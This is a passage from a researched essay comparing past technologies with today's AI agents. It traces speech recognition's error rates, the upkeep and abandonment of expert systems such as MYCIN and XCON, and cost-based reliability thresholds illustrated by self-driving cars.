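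He also argued on scientific grounds that people do not hear every word distinctly, but know roughly what a conversation is about and guess the rest. A machine that could type whatever anyone said would therefore need intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's.

Many researchers agreed that speech recognition programs needed knowledge. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended that programs draw on six levels of knowledge, from raw sound up to meaning. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for several attempts to build such programs. One of them, Hearsay, built at Carnegie Mellon University, had a module for each kind of knowledge, and the modules worked together to produce the transcript.

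A simpler idea won, as Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recount. The program searches for the sequence of words that maximises

P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that those words would produce the recorded sounds. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words, which programs estimated by counting short runs of words in large collections of text. The acoustic model was usually a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a chain of unobserved states that produce sounds with probabilities estimated from recordings.

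The method beat the hand-built alternatives, even though linguists knew that language does not really work like such a chain. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, recalls IBM's Fred Jelinek telling a workshop in 1985 that performance went up whenever his group fired a linguist.

DARPA and NIST also organised common tests, in which research groups trained their programs on shared recordings and NIST scored them on new ones. The material became harder over the years, from small vocabularies to newspaper articles read aloud, then news broadcasts, then telephone conversations. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a best error rate of 13.5% on broadcasts, down from 16.2% a year earlier. In one of NIST's own collections, 10.3% of the words in the human-made captions were wrong.

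### Switchboard

Telephone conversation was much harder. The best-known collection, Switchboard, consists of calls between strangers who discuss a set topic, and they hesitate, correct themselves and swallow words. Many later results use the calls in a test that NIST (2000) ran that March. These are some of the best results by year:

| Year | Word error rate | System and test |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | IBM, early test |
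| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University, 2000 test |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM, a newer NIST test |
| 2014 | 10.4% | IBM, 2000 test |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM, 2000 test |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft, 2000 test |
| 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft, 2000 test |
| 2022 | 4.3% | Best published result, 2000 test |

The speech recognition error rate fell by about two thirds from 1995 to 2004, by only a third from 2004 to 2014, and by half from 2014 to 2017. The early comparisons are rough because the tests differed.

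The plateau of the 2000s was real but probably less flat than it looked. NIST kept changing the test calls, and some of the newer ones came from mobile phones, so the error rates on its chart could stay level even if systems had improved somewhat, much as stricter rules obscured improvement in the Glidden tours. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a new series of tests that began in 2002 and included telephone conversations. After 2004 this kind of testing largely stopped, and outsiders had little new evidence.

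### "Rest in Peas"

In *Rest in Peas*, published in May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, while people managed as much as 98%. Faster computers and more text had driven the earlier progress, but more of either no longer helped. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and Microsoft had shelved a related project to extract word meanings from dictionaries. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end, and that the arrival of artificial intelligence, which many people had expected to follow from speech recognition, was in doubt too.

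His first conclusion was reasonable, but the second also assumed that nobody would find a better approach, and the error rates could not support that assumption.

The industry's answer was not much better. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared Fortner to someone declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly to the moon, and blamed most of the technology's apparent limits on false assumptions and wrong uses. This defended speech recognition as it stood, but a technology can be useful for some jobs and still have stopped improving. Plenty of people did find it useful. Physics Today's *Computers make strides in recognizing speech* (2010), a summary of a New York Times article published weeks after Fortner's essay, mentions routine conversations in doctors' offices and basic questioning at military checkpoints.

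### What ended the plateau

The error rate started falling quickly again when researchers replaced part of the acoustic model with a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units whose connections change during training. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) compared the old and new versions on recorded phone calls. With both trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the error rate dropped from 27.4% to 18.5%, a third fewer errors. The old method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. Both error rates are higher than IBM's 15.2% of 2004 because the systems were simpler and the calls different.

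So a change of method came first, but it also made data and computing power useful again. The clearest figures come from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), which reports results for separate parts of Microsoft's system. One of the system's networks, with an older type of language model, had an error rate of 10.0% on Switchboard after training on 300 hours of speech and 8.6% after 2,000 hours. Neural language models cut the error rate to 6.6%, and combining several networks cut it to 5.8%.

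Such experiments were feasible only with enough computing power. Training on a single graphics processor would have taken many weeks or even months, and Microsoft cut this to between one and three weeks by spreading the work over many processors. The same network took almost 12 seconds to analyse one second of speech on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.15 seconds on a graphics processor.

Fortner was therefore right that more data and faster machines had stopped helping the old systems, but wrong to expect this to hold for every system. Pierce was partly right that knowledge of language mattered. The neural language models removed nearly a quarter of the remaining errors, but they learned this knowledge from text, and nobody had to build a native speaker's understanding first.

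### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, describe research, including their own, that had already shown in the 1990s that fairly simple neural networks could do part of the acoustic model's job. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, used a neural network to transcribe news broadcasts and examined how network size interacted with the amount of training data.

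*Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995) argues that researchers had tuned the leading approach for so long that almost any really new one would do worse at first. A field that rewarded only lower error rates would therefore reject the ideas it needed. This is a good explanation of how progress can stall on a task that is still possible. But it doesn't identify the winning idea or give a date, and it would have been just as true of a dozen approaches that failed.

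Better evidence appeared shortly before Fortner wrote. At a workshop in December 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented deep networks that beat other methods at identifying individual speech sounds in a small collection of sentences read aloud. The result was public, like Wilbur Wright's 1903 lecture, and a specialist could have given it some weight. But telephone conversations were much harder to transcribe, and nobody could responsibly have promised that errors would fall by a third within two years.

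### Human parity

Microsoft's 2016 result became famous because the company compared it with human performance. The human error rate on such calls was often quoted as 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" of uncertain origin, so they measured the rate themselves. A commercial firm already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person typing and a second correcting. One week Microsoft added NIST's test calls to this work without comment. The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, with each speaker on a separate channel.

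| | Professional transcribers | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers, set topic) | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome (friends and family) | 11.3% | 11.0% |

Each set has a little over 21,000 words, so the lead on Switchboard amounts to about 20 words. The machine also made much the same mistakes as people, mostly on short words such as "and" and "it". It had particular trouble telling "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on, from "uh", which means the speaker wants to continue. In a follow-up study by Microsoft researchers, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), people asked to tell the machine's errors from a human transcriber's did little better than chance.

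IBM disputed the claim within months. It had its own transcribers transcribe the test calls more carefully, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) puts their error rates at 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. On those figures, parity was close on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. The Switchboard test was also easier for machines than it should have been, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training recordings. Later in 2017, Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's transcribers.

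The "human level" of accuracy depended on how carefully people transcribed. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on other calls, in which transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked extremely carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly.

At rates this low, mistakes in the reference transcripts noticeably affect the measured error. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) lowered the record to 2.3% by correcting those mistakes and changing the scoring rules. Some of the apparent slowdown after 2017 was therefore due to the test rather than the speech recognition systems.

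### Dictation, call menus and phones

People adopted speech recognition before it matched human accuracy, and adoption followed the error rate only loosely. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program to take dictation at a normal speaking pace, went on sale in 1997. Its task was easier than a Switchboard recogniser's because it could learn one person's voice, and that person was trying to be understood. For someone who speaks 130 words a minute, types 40, and needs ten seconds to fix each error, dictating 200 words instead of typing them saves about three and a half minutes. That is enough time to fix about 21 errors, so dictation saves time overall only if the error rate is below about 10%. For a good typist, the rate must be much lower. Doctors, who often paid someone else to type their notes, had more reason to switch.

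Call menus could work when transcribing free conversation was still hopeless, because the caller had only a few possible answers. Fortner conceded that saying "one" into a phone worked about as well as pressing the button. Companies that used the menus also saved on wages, while their callers put up with the errors. Moore reports that researchers in 1997 expected cost-cutting to drive the adoption of such menus and thought callers might get no choice.

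They were less successful at predicting when it would become normal to book flights by talking to a computer on the phone. In *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer (2023) show that the median forecast was 2007 in a 1997 survey and 2032 in a 2015 survey. In the 2015 survey, 41% of respondents answered "never", presumably because people were booking on websites instead.

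*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) calls Siri, the phone assistant Apple launched in 2011, arguably the field's most important milestone up to then. People made short requests, saw on the screen what Siri had recognised, and could try again. They adopted the technology before it was highly reliable, and their use helped to make it so. Huang and colleagues explain that what people do after a voice search partly shows whether the system recognised their words correctly, so companies could collect enormous amounts of roughly labelled speech.

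### The errors that remain

By April 2026, the best error rates on clear speech read aloud were between 1.5% and 2%, according to *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) from the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. The site lists recordings with background noise, overlapping talk and varied accents as harder. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova and Flynn (2021) warned that systems with impressive scores could perform poorly on tasks the benchmarks didn't test.

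Error rates also differ between groups of speakers. In 2020 a team led by Allison Koenecke at Stanford ran interviews with Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Systems have improved since, but a single error rate for English can still hide such a gap.

Newer systems can also invent text. Many of them write a transcript one word at a time, predicting each word from the audio and the words already written, so they may continue with something plausible when the audio is silent or unclear. Koenecke and others tested OpenAI's Whisper in 2023 and found that about 1% of clips produced transcripts containing whole phrases nobody had spoken. Nearly two fifths of these inventions were harmful in some way, for instance because they added violence to an innocent remark. The change of method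 that lowered the error rate also made this kind of error harder to catch, because a fluent invented sentence can pass unnoticed, while older recognisers' mistakes tended to be obvious. These inventions also have little effect on the word error rate.

### Decades of forecasts

Optimists have a poor record in speech recognition too. In 1976 Raj Reddy, one of the field's leaders, predicted that within ten years someone could build a $20,000 system for connected speech. It took longer, though such systems eventually cost far less.

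From 1997, Roger Moore and later Ricard Marxer asked researchers at a regular workshop when various things would happen. The organisers kept the first results out of print because they feared the effect on funders. In both 1997 and 2003 the most common answers lay about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain so for another 25. These are the median answers to two of the questions, with the share who said "never":

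| Survey | Machines as accurate as the average human transcriber | Most systems have abandoned hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 (9%) | not asked |
| 2003 | 2030 (19%) | 2040 (41%) |
| 2009 | 2035 (19%) | 2033 (29%) |
| 2015 | 2030 (4%) | 2025 (9%) |
| 2021 | 2030 (0%) | 2025 (0%) |

Researchers became more pessimistic during the plateau and more hopeful after it ended, so they seem to have projected the recent past forward, much as Fortner did. In 2009, two years before Seide and colleagues published their result, 29% of survey respondents thought the field would never abandon hidden Markov models. The 2009 survey found no link between years in the field and optimism or pessimism. In 2021, respondents still put human accuracy nine years away, although Microsoft had matched IBM's transcribers on Switchboard four years earlier. They presumably had harder kinds of speech in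 mind. The samples are small, with only 21 respondents in 2021, and some of the questions are vague.

The flat error rates of the 2000s were good evidence that hidden Markov models, as people then built them, were near their limit, but poor evidence about whether a machine could ever transcribe a phone call. Even someone who understood this in 2005 would have had little basis for predicting whether error rates would start falling again in 2012 or 2040. Forecasters have the same difficulty with the recent trend in AI agents, though it is steep rather than flat. The methods behind it could stall too, and a stall would not show that machines could never do the work.

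## Expert systems: good trial results, high upkeep

People adopted speech recognition while it still made many mistakes, and its error rate fell, stalled and fell again. By contrast, some expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s, did about as well as human specialists in early trials, yet most of the well-publicised ones were out of use within a few years. A forecast based only on their error rates would have been much too optimistic.

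### From rule to advice

An expert system gives advice by applying IF-THEN rules that its builders have collected from human experts. A text from the Computer History Museum includes a rule from a system that diagnosed faults in Campbell Soup's cookers: if the temperature is off at a certain cooling spray, the air signals are correct and a particular valve is not open, then that valve is faulty. The rules are separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that decides which rule to apply next, so in principle people can add rules without changing the rest of the program.

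MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. Here is an invented and simplified rule in its style:

> IF the infection is meningitis,
> and no organism is visible in the spinal fluid under a microscope,
> and the patient has had a headache for at least a week,
> THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis.

The 0.4 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty. The program would get from this rule to a prescription as follows:

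1. It starts from the question of which organisms the treatment must cover, and looks for rules whose conclusions bear on it. Working from the question back to the evidence in this way is known as backward chaining.
2. It checks each condition against the facts it has, tries to derive missing facts from other rules, and otherwise asks the doctor. Suppose the doctor types that no organism is visible and that the headache began nine days ago, but gives the second answer a certainty of only 0.8 because the patient is confused.
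3. It multiplies the certainty of the weakest condition by that of the rule: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
4. A second rule supports tuberculosis at 0.5 because a relative has the disease. The program combines the two: 0.32 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.66.
5. Tuberculosis is now likely enough to treat. The program picks a small set of drugs that covers it and the other likely organisms, avoids any that the patient's allergies, age or liver disease rule out, and works out the doses.

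A doctor who doubted the advice could ask for the reasoning, and the program would display the rules it had used.

### The blind trial of 1979

An earlier test of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from a computer and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's medical faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same case summaries. The human prescribers had no time limit and could use any reference books. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing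 that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Judgements of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
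| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member, 52 favourable judgements to 50, was too small to mean anything. Seven successes in ten cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The trial shows that MYCIN was in the same range as good specialists and well above a student. It also shows how much specialists disagree. In one case, four judges would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected its advice.

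Yu and colleagues measured MYCIN's success rate on ten written summaries of patients who all had the kind of disease it had rules for, and concluded that the data demonstrated its "reliability". They did not test whether it would detect that a patient had something else.

### Why hospitals did not use it

MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation before doctors could rely on it. The blind trial three years later did not settle whether doctors would accept it, whether patients would do better, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible.

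The main practical obstacle was probably data entry. Hospitals had no electronic records for MYCIN to read, so a doctor had to type answers to its questions one by one. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (2014) cites two research groups in a different branch of medicine who thought that the time needed to enter data was the main limit on such systems.

Doctors could also avoid missing treatable causes without a computer. The physicians who had treated the ten patients never missed one either, because they tended to give several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough. Overprescribing has side effects, but it protected patients from the worst mistake.

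MYCIN would also have needed someone to keep it up to date. In one of the ten cases, it benefited because Stanford's infectious disease specialists had added to its rules a treatment that had so far appeared only in recent journals. Shortliffe and colleagues wrote that experts could easily update and correct its knowledge. But *Advanced Information Systems* reports that the rules were difficult to set up, and that when MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion it was hard to find the rule responsible. Its developers built a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help.

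### XCON

The most famous commercial expert system had a job that was much easier to fit into. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Staff called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

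In December 1978 DEC turned to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounts writing a first version, R1, in about three months. DEC later renamed it XCON. The program works forwards from the order. At each step it finds the rules whose conditions match the partly configured machine and applies one, continuing until none match.

In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked the program's output on 50 real orders. The first order took them eight hours and later ones about an hour each. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these were at a level of detail that the human editors did not work out. DEC put the program to work in January 1980 and expected that it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, and many people at DEC were upset.

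They probably should not have been surprised, because the trial had predicted performance in the field quite well. The reports fell about equally into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and mistaken complaints. Only the first three were XCON's fault, so it was failing on roughly 24% of orders. The trial had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24%. The match is partly luck, since one order can contain several mistakes and the factories may have missed some. People had assumed that fixing those 12 mistakes would remove most of the faults, but 50 orders were a tiny sample of what customers might ask for.

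DEC could tolerate this failure rate because a technical editor examined every diagram before anyone built the machine. The maintainers also used the problem reports to decide which rules to add. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98% and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The savings are hard to verify because they depend on what DEC would have done without XCON, but the improvement in accuracy is a good example of reliability growth.

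It needed ever more rules, though:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979, demonstration | 250 |
| September 1979, before the trial | 750 |
| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987 about half of the rules, some 3,100, were changing every year, or 12 every working day. A rule reproduced by the University of Auckland shows why. It covers fitting options into cabinets, and it applies only if the computer is not one of five named VAX models. Whenever DEC brought out a new model, someone had to find rules like this and decide whether the new machine belonged on the list.

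McDermott and his colleagues needed less than one person-year to get XCON through its trial. DEC then set up a group of 12 people to run it: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work out how the factories should use it. The maintainers took about three months to learn the programming language. Polit, one of DEC's AI engineers, says in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. DEC later trained new maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought upkeep was probably an expert system's largest cost, and Wright (1993), writing about a rival approach, calls it the most serious drawback of XCON's design. By 1987 DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language, mainly to make changes easier.

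DEC could afford this upkeep because it had so many orders. If 12 maintainers cost $100,000 each per year (an invented figure), DEC would have spent $1.2 million a year to save $25 million. A company with equally varied products but a twentieth of the orders would have saved $1.25 million and needed nearly as many maintainers, so maintenance would have used up almost all of its savings.

### Brittleness and the experts' missing knowledge

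Expert systems often failed abruptly when a case fell outside their rules, a weakness known as brittleness. A junior doctor will usually recognise an unfamiliar case and ask a colleague, but a rule-based program has no general knowledge to fall back on and applies whichever rules match. If someone had entered a patient whose headache came from a brain tumour, MYCIN would presumably have gone on asking about bacteria. XCON's first version assumed that every computer's cabinets stood in a single line in an indefinitely long room, so it could not work out the length of some of the cables. Adding a more realistic representation of rooms took about three months of work.

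Experts could not simply list the rules needed to improve the program, but they remembered a rule when they saw the program break it. In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed that the demonstration version had about half the knowledge it needed, since it already configured simple orders correctly. It actually had a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts also swore that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job, but they had left things out.

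People who see an impressive demonstration of an AI agent may make the same estimate, because a system that handles the ordinary cases can look half finished when most of the work remains.

### What became of the early systems

The best evidence about how long expert systems lasted comes from a telephone survey in *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which traced an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. About a third were still thriving in 1992. If companies dropped the others at a constant rate, they dropped around 20% of the remaining systems each year.

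Most of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic goals. Gill found that they were abandoned mainly for managerial reasons. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from building it to maintaining it, or the company's priorities changed.

This is important evidence that errors were not the main problem, but the catalogue listed systems that people had reported as successes, so others may have done worse. Some of the managerial reasons were also partly technical. A developer's departure ends a system only if nobody else can understand its rules, and XCON's history suggests that newcomers found large sets of rules hard to understand. A system that was easier to maintain would have stayed in use despite some of the same bad management.

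The experience of Nokia's research centre makes the reasons more concrete. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, follow eight systems that they and their colleagues built in the late 1980s:

- DXCON configured telephone exchanges. It was slow, with some operations taking half an hour, but Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries and dropped it only when the fixed-line business shrank.
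- CabCon designed cables. Its rules did not cover enough kinds of cable, and correcting its proposals by hand was clumsy, so it never got much beyond trial use.
- RFT helped engineers design radio circuits. The prototype of its design rules was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules current proved extremely difficult. Engineers went on using its graphical interface long after the rules had gone.
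- Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly preferred to move the tasks around themselves.

Brittleness contributed to CabCon's failure, and upkeep contributed to RFT's. DXCON ended because of a market change unrelated to its performance.

Expert systems did not disappear, either. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few rule-based systems ever to become operational. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found published records of 440 in business use, almost all in papers from 1986 or later. Those papers describe systems when they were new, so the survey is compatible with Gill's finding that most did not last.

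### The end of the Lisp machine

The companies that sold expert systems technology did worse than the technology. Most of the early software was written in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, and firms such as Symbolics built expensive workstations to run it. A 1985 forecast put the AI market at more than $4 billion by 1990, with specialised computers as the largest part. The actual market was about a tenth of that size.

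In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares that boom with the present one, Senator (2026) explains that general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun had far more customers than Lisp machines and soon overtook them at a much lower price. Lisp machines hardly caught on in Britain. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British companies, found simple systems in use, and agreed with an industry analyst that software for ordinary personal computers dominated the market.

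Other firms sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules. This was not a good business, because most of the expense was in collecting the rules, which the customer still had to do. Senator traces four of the best-known vendors, none of which still exists.

The programs could often move to cheaper machines. Nokia's system for designing industrial plants began on a Symbolics workstation, moved to Sun and then to Windows, and became the product of a separate company. Oracle and other companies also added rules to their database software. Today's business-rule software works on the same principle as an expert system. A bank or insurer keeps its lending or pricing rules separate from its other programs, so that staff can change them when policy changes. This suits jobs where the company makes the rules itself and has already written them down, so nobody has to extract them from an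 expert.

### Did unreliability kill expert systems?

The usual moral is only partly right. MYCIN had a good success rate but nobody adopted it, while XCON went into daily use when it was getting about a quarter of its orders wrong. XCON then became harder to maintain as it became more accurate. But error rate and upkeep are connected, because an expert system that nobody updates becomes less accurate as the world changes. Many companies could have had a reliable system if they had been willing to keep paying for its upkeep. The five questions for every comparison case cover how often a technology fails and whether that rate is falling, but not what it costs to keep the rate low.

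Agents built on language models will not repeat the worst of this, because nobody has to enter their general knowledge by hand. They learn it from text, and Senator points out that this knowledge is extensive and easily accessible, though it may be wrong. They can also make a reasonable attempt at cases nobody foresaw, but their failures are harder to predict, since even rewording an instruction can cause errors.

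Agents will still need some of this upkeep, though. DEC had no single source for the descriptions of 420 components it needed, and collecting them took three months of work. An agent doing XCON's job would need the same information, kept current. It would also lack whatever the experts had never written down.

Learned systems are harder to correct than expert systems in one respect. McDermott and an engineer at DEC could fix the 12 mistakes in the trial by correcting rules or component descriptions. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that people can barely interpret, so its developers have to retrain it, or its users have to add an instruction that may not work. After either fix, someone should test whether the model's other behaviour has changed, and test again when the supplier replaces the model.

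AI agents could fit poorly into the surrounding work in almost the same way that expert systems did. About 20% of DEC's orders were incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made it less useful. The factory built what it could from the parts ordered while someone asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use XCON's diagram of the completed machine, even though the diagram was correct. The fix took less than a month of work once someone had mentioned the problem. Agents have an advantage because they can use the same files and programs as the people they work with, but they too can finish a task correctly in a form that the next person can't use.

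Suppliers could collapse again, but that would be weak evidence about whether agents work. If cheaper models drove some of today's AI companies out of business, their customers could switch and pay less, much as Nokia did when it left Symbolics. For a stable, repetitive job, the cheaper alternative may be an ordinary program, which an agent can often write.

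## Setting the reliability a job requires

A job's *required reliability* is the success rate at which using a system for it becomes worthwhile. It depends mostly on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone catches it in time. XCON was useful even while it got about a quarter of its orders wrong, because an editor checked its work, but Britain grounded the Comet over far rarer failures.

### Two thresholds

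Suppose a person charges $100 for a job and an agent can attempt it for $5. Someone checks the agent's work for $20, and if it is wrong, the person does the job after all. (All these figures are invented.) If the agent's success rate is p, a finished job costs on average

5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100

dollars, which is less than $100 whenever p is above 25%. In general, an agent whose work someone checks is worth using if

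success rate > (agent cost + checking cost) ÷ human cost

At a success rate of 50%, the agent saves $25 per job even though half its work goes in the bin.

Now suppose that nobody checks, and that each wrong result causes a loss of $10,000, including the cost of putting it right. The average cost becomes 5 + (1 − p) × 10,000. To keep this below $100, the agent must fail on fewer than 95 jobs in 10,000. An unchecked agent is therefore worth using if

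success rate > 1 − (human cost − agent cost) ÷ loss per failure

which here comes to just over 99%. It is the same agent doing the same job, but without the check it needs to succeed 99% of the time instead of 25%.

The user should keep checking the agent's work even at a 99% success rate. A check costs $20, and catching a failure replaces a $10,000 loss with a $100 repeat of the job, so checking saves money until the success rate exceeds about 99.8% (a failure rate of 20/9,900). At a success rate of 99.05%, an unchecked job costs as much as a person's work, while a checked one costs about $26.

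The first formula assumes that checks catch every error and that a person redoes failed work from scratch. Changing the second assumption can change the threshold a lot. If a person can usually repair a failed attempt for $50, the agent is worth using even if it never gets a job completely right. If a typical failure costs $200 to clean up and redo, the agent needs a success rate of 62.5%. If attempts are independent, letting the agent retry leaves the 25% threshold unchanged but increases the savings above it. Retrying doesn't help if the agent fails the same task every time.

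The second formula also assumes that the human worker never makes mistakes. If the person gets 1% of jobs wrong, and each error causes the same loss as an agent's error, the unchecked agent needs to be only about 98% reliable.

### Cars that drive themselves

Driving requires high reliability because nobody can review a turn before the car makes it. A safety driver can watch the road and take over, but then the company still has to pay a driver.

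In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, went 7.4 miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course. Five finished, led by Stanford's in just under seven hours, and all but one went further than the best vehicle of 2004. The calculation used for the Thousand Miles Trial gives the 2005 vehicles about a 31% chance of lasting 100 miles, compared with 94% for the cars of 1900.

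Progress was very encouraging, and demonstrations on ordinary roads soon looked even better. Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. But Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

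A perfect ride was weak evidence that a car was reliable. A car that needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles will complete a 20-mile demonstration without trouble 98% of the time, so one demonstration barely distinguishes it from a car that needs rescuing once every million miles.

Karpathy, quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, explains the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years, and that more remained.

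One reason to expect this pattern is that the remaining failures are rare and unlike each other. Engineers need about ten times as many miles to find each one, and fixing it may do nothing for the rest. A growing fleet partly makes up for this. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said something a human driver might experience once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or month. Karpathy's rule is one engineer's rough impression, and he was unsure even of the number of nines. But Rabanser and colleagues make a similar assumption about agents.

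Many companies gave up on developing self-driving cars. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, was once valued at $30 billion and had about 400 cars in San Francisco in 2023. That October, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because regulators said it had misrepresented the incident. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber and Lyft had already sold their self-driving units, and Argo had closed.

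Cruise also shows that "loss per failure" can be much larger than the damage done. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million. If removing the driver saved $1 per mile (another invented figure), the second formula would allow one extra death per 13 million miles, so it would approve a car that killed people about seven times as often as human drivers do. No regulator would license that car, and the people it killed would mostly not be the ones saving money. In practice, a driverless car must be clearly safer than a human driver.

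### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to go to show this. If the chance of a death is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be confident to degree C that the true rate is below F, a fleet must drive without a death until that chance has fallen to 1 − C:

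n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Even this much driving would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires observing roughly a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

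The same formula works for any task with a clear success or failure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 consecutive successes, or about 3,000 to show 99.9%. The test attempts also have to resemble the work the agent will do.

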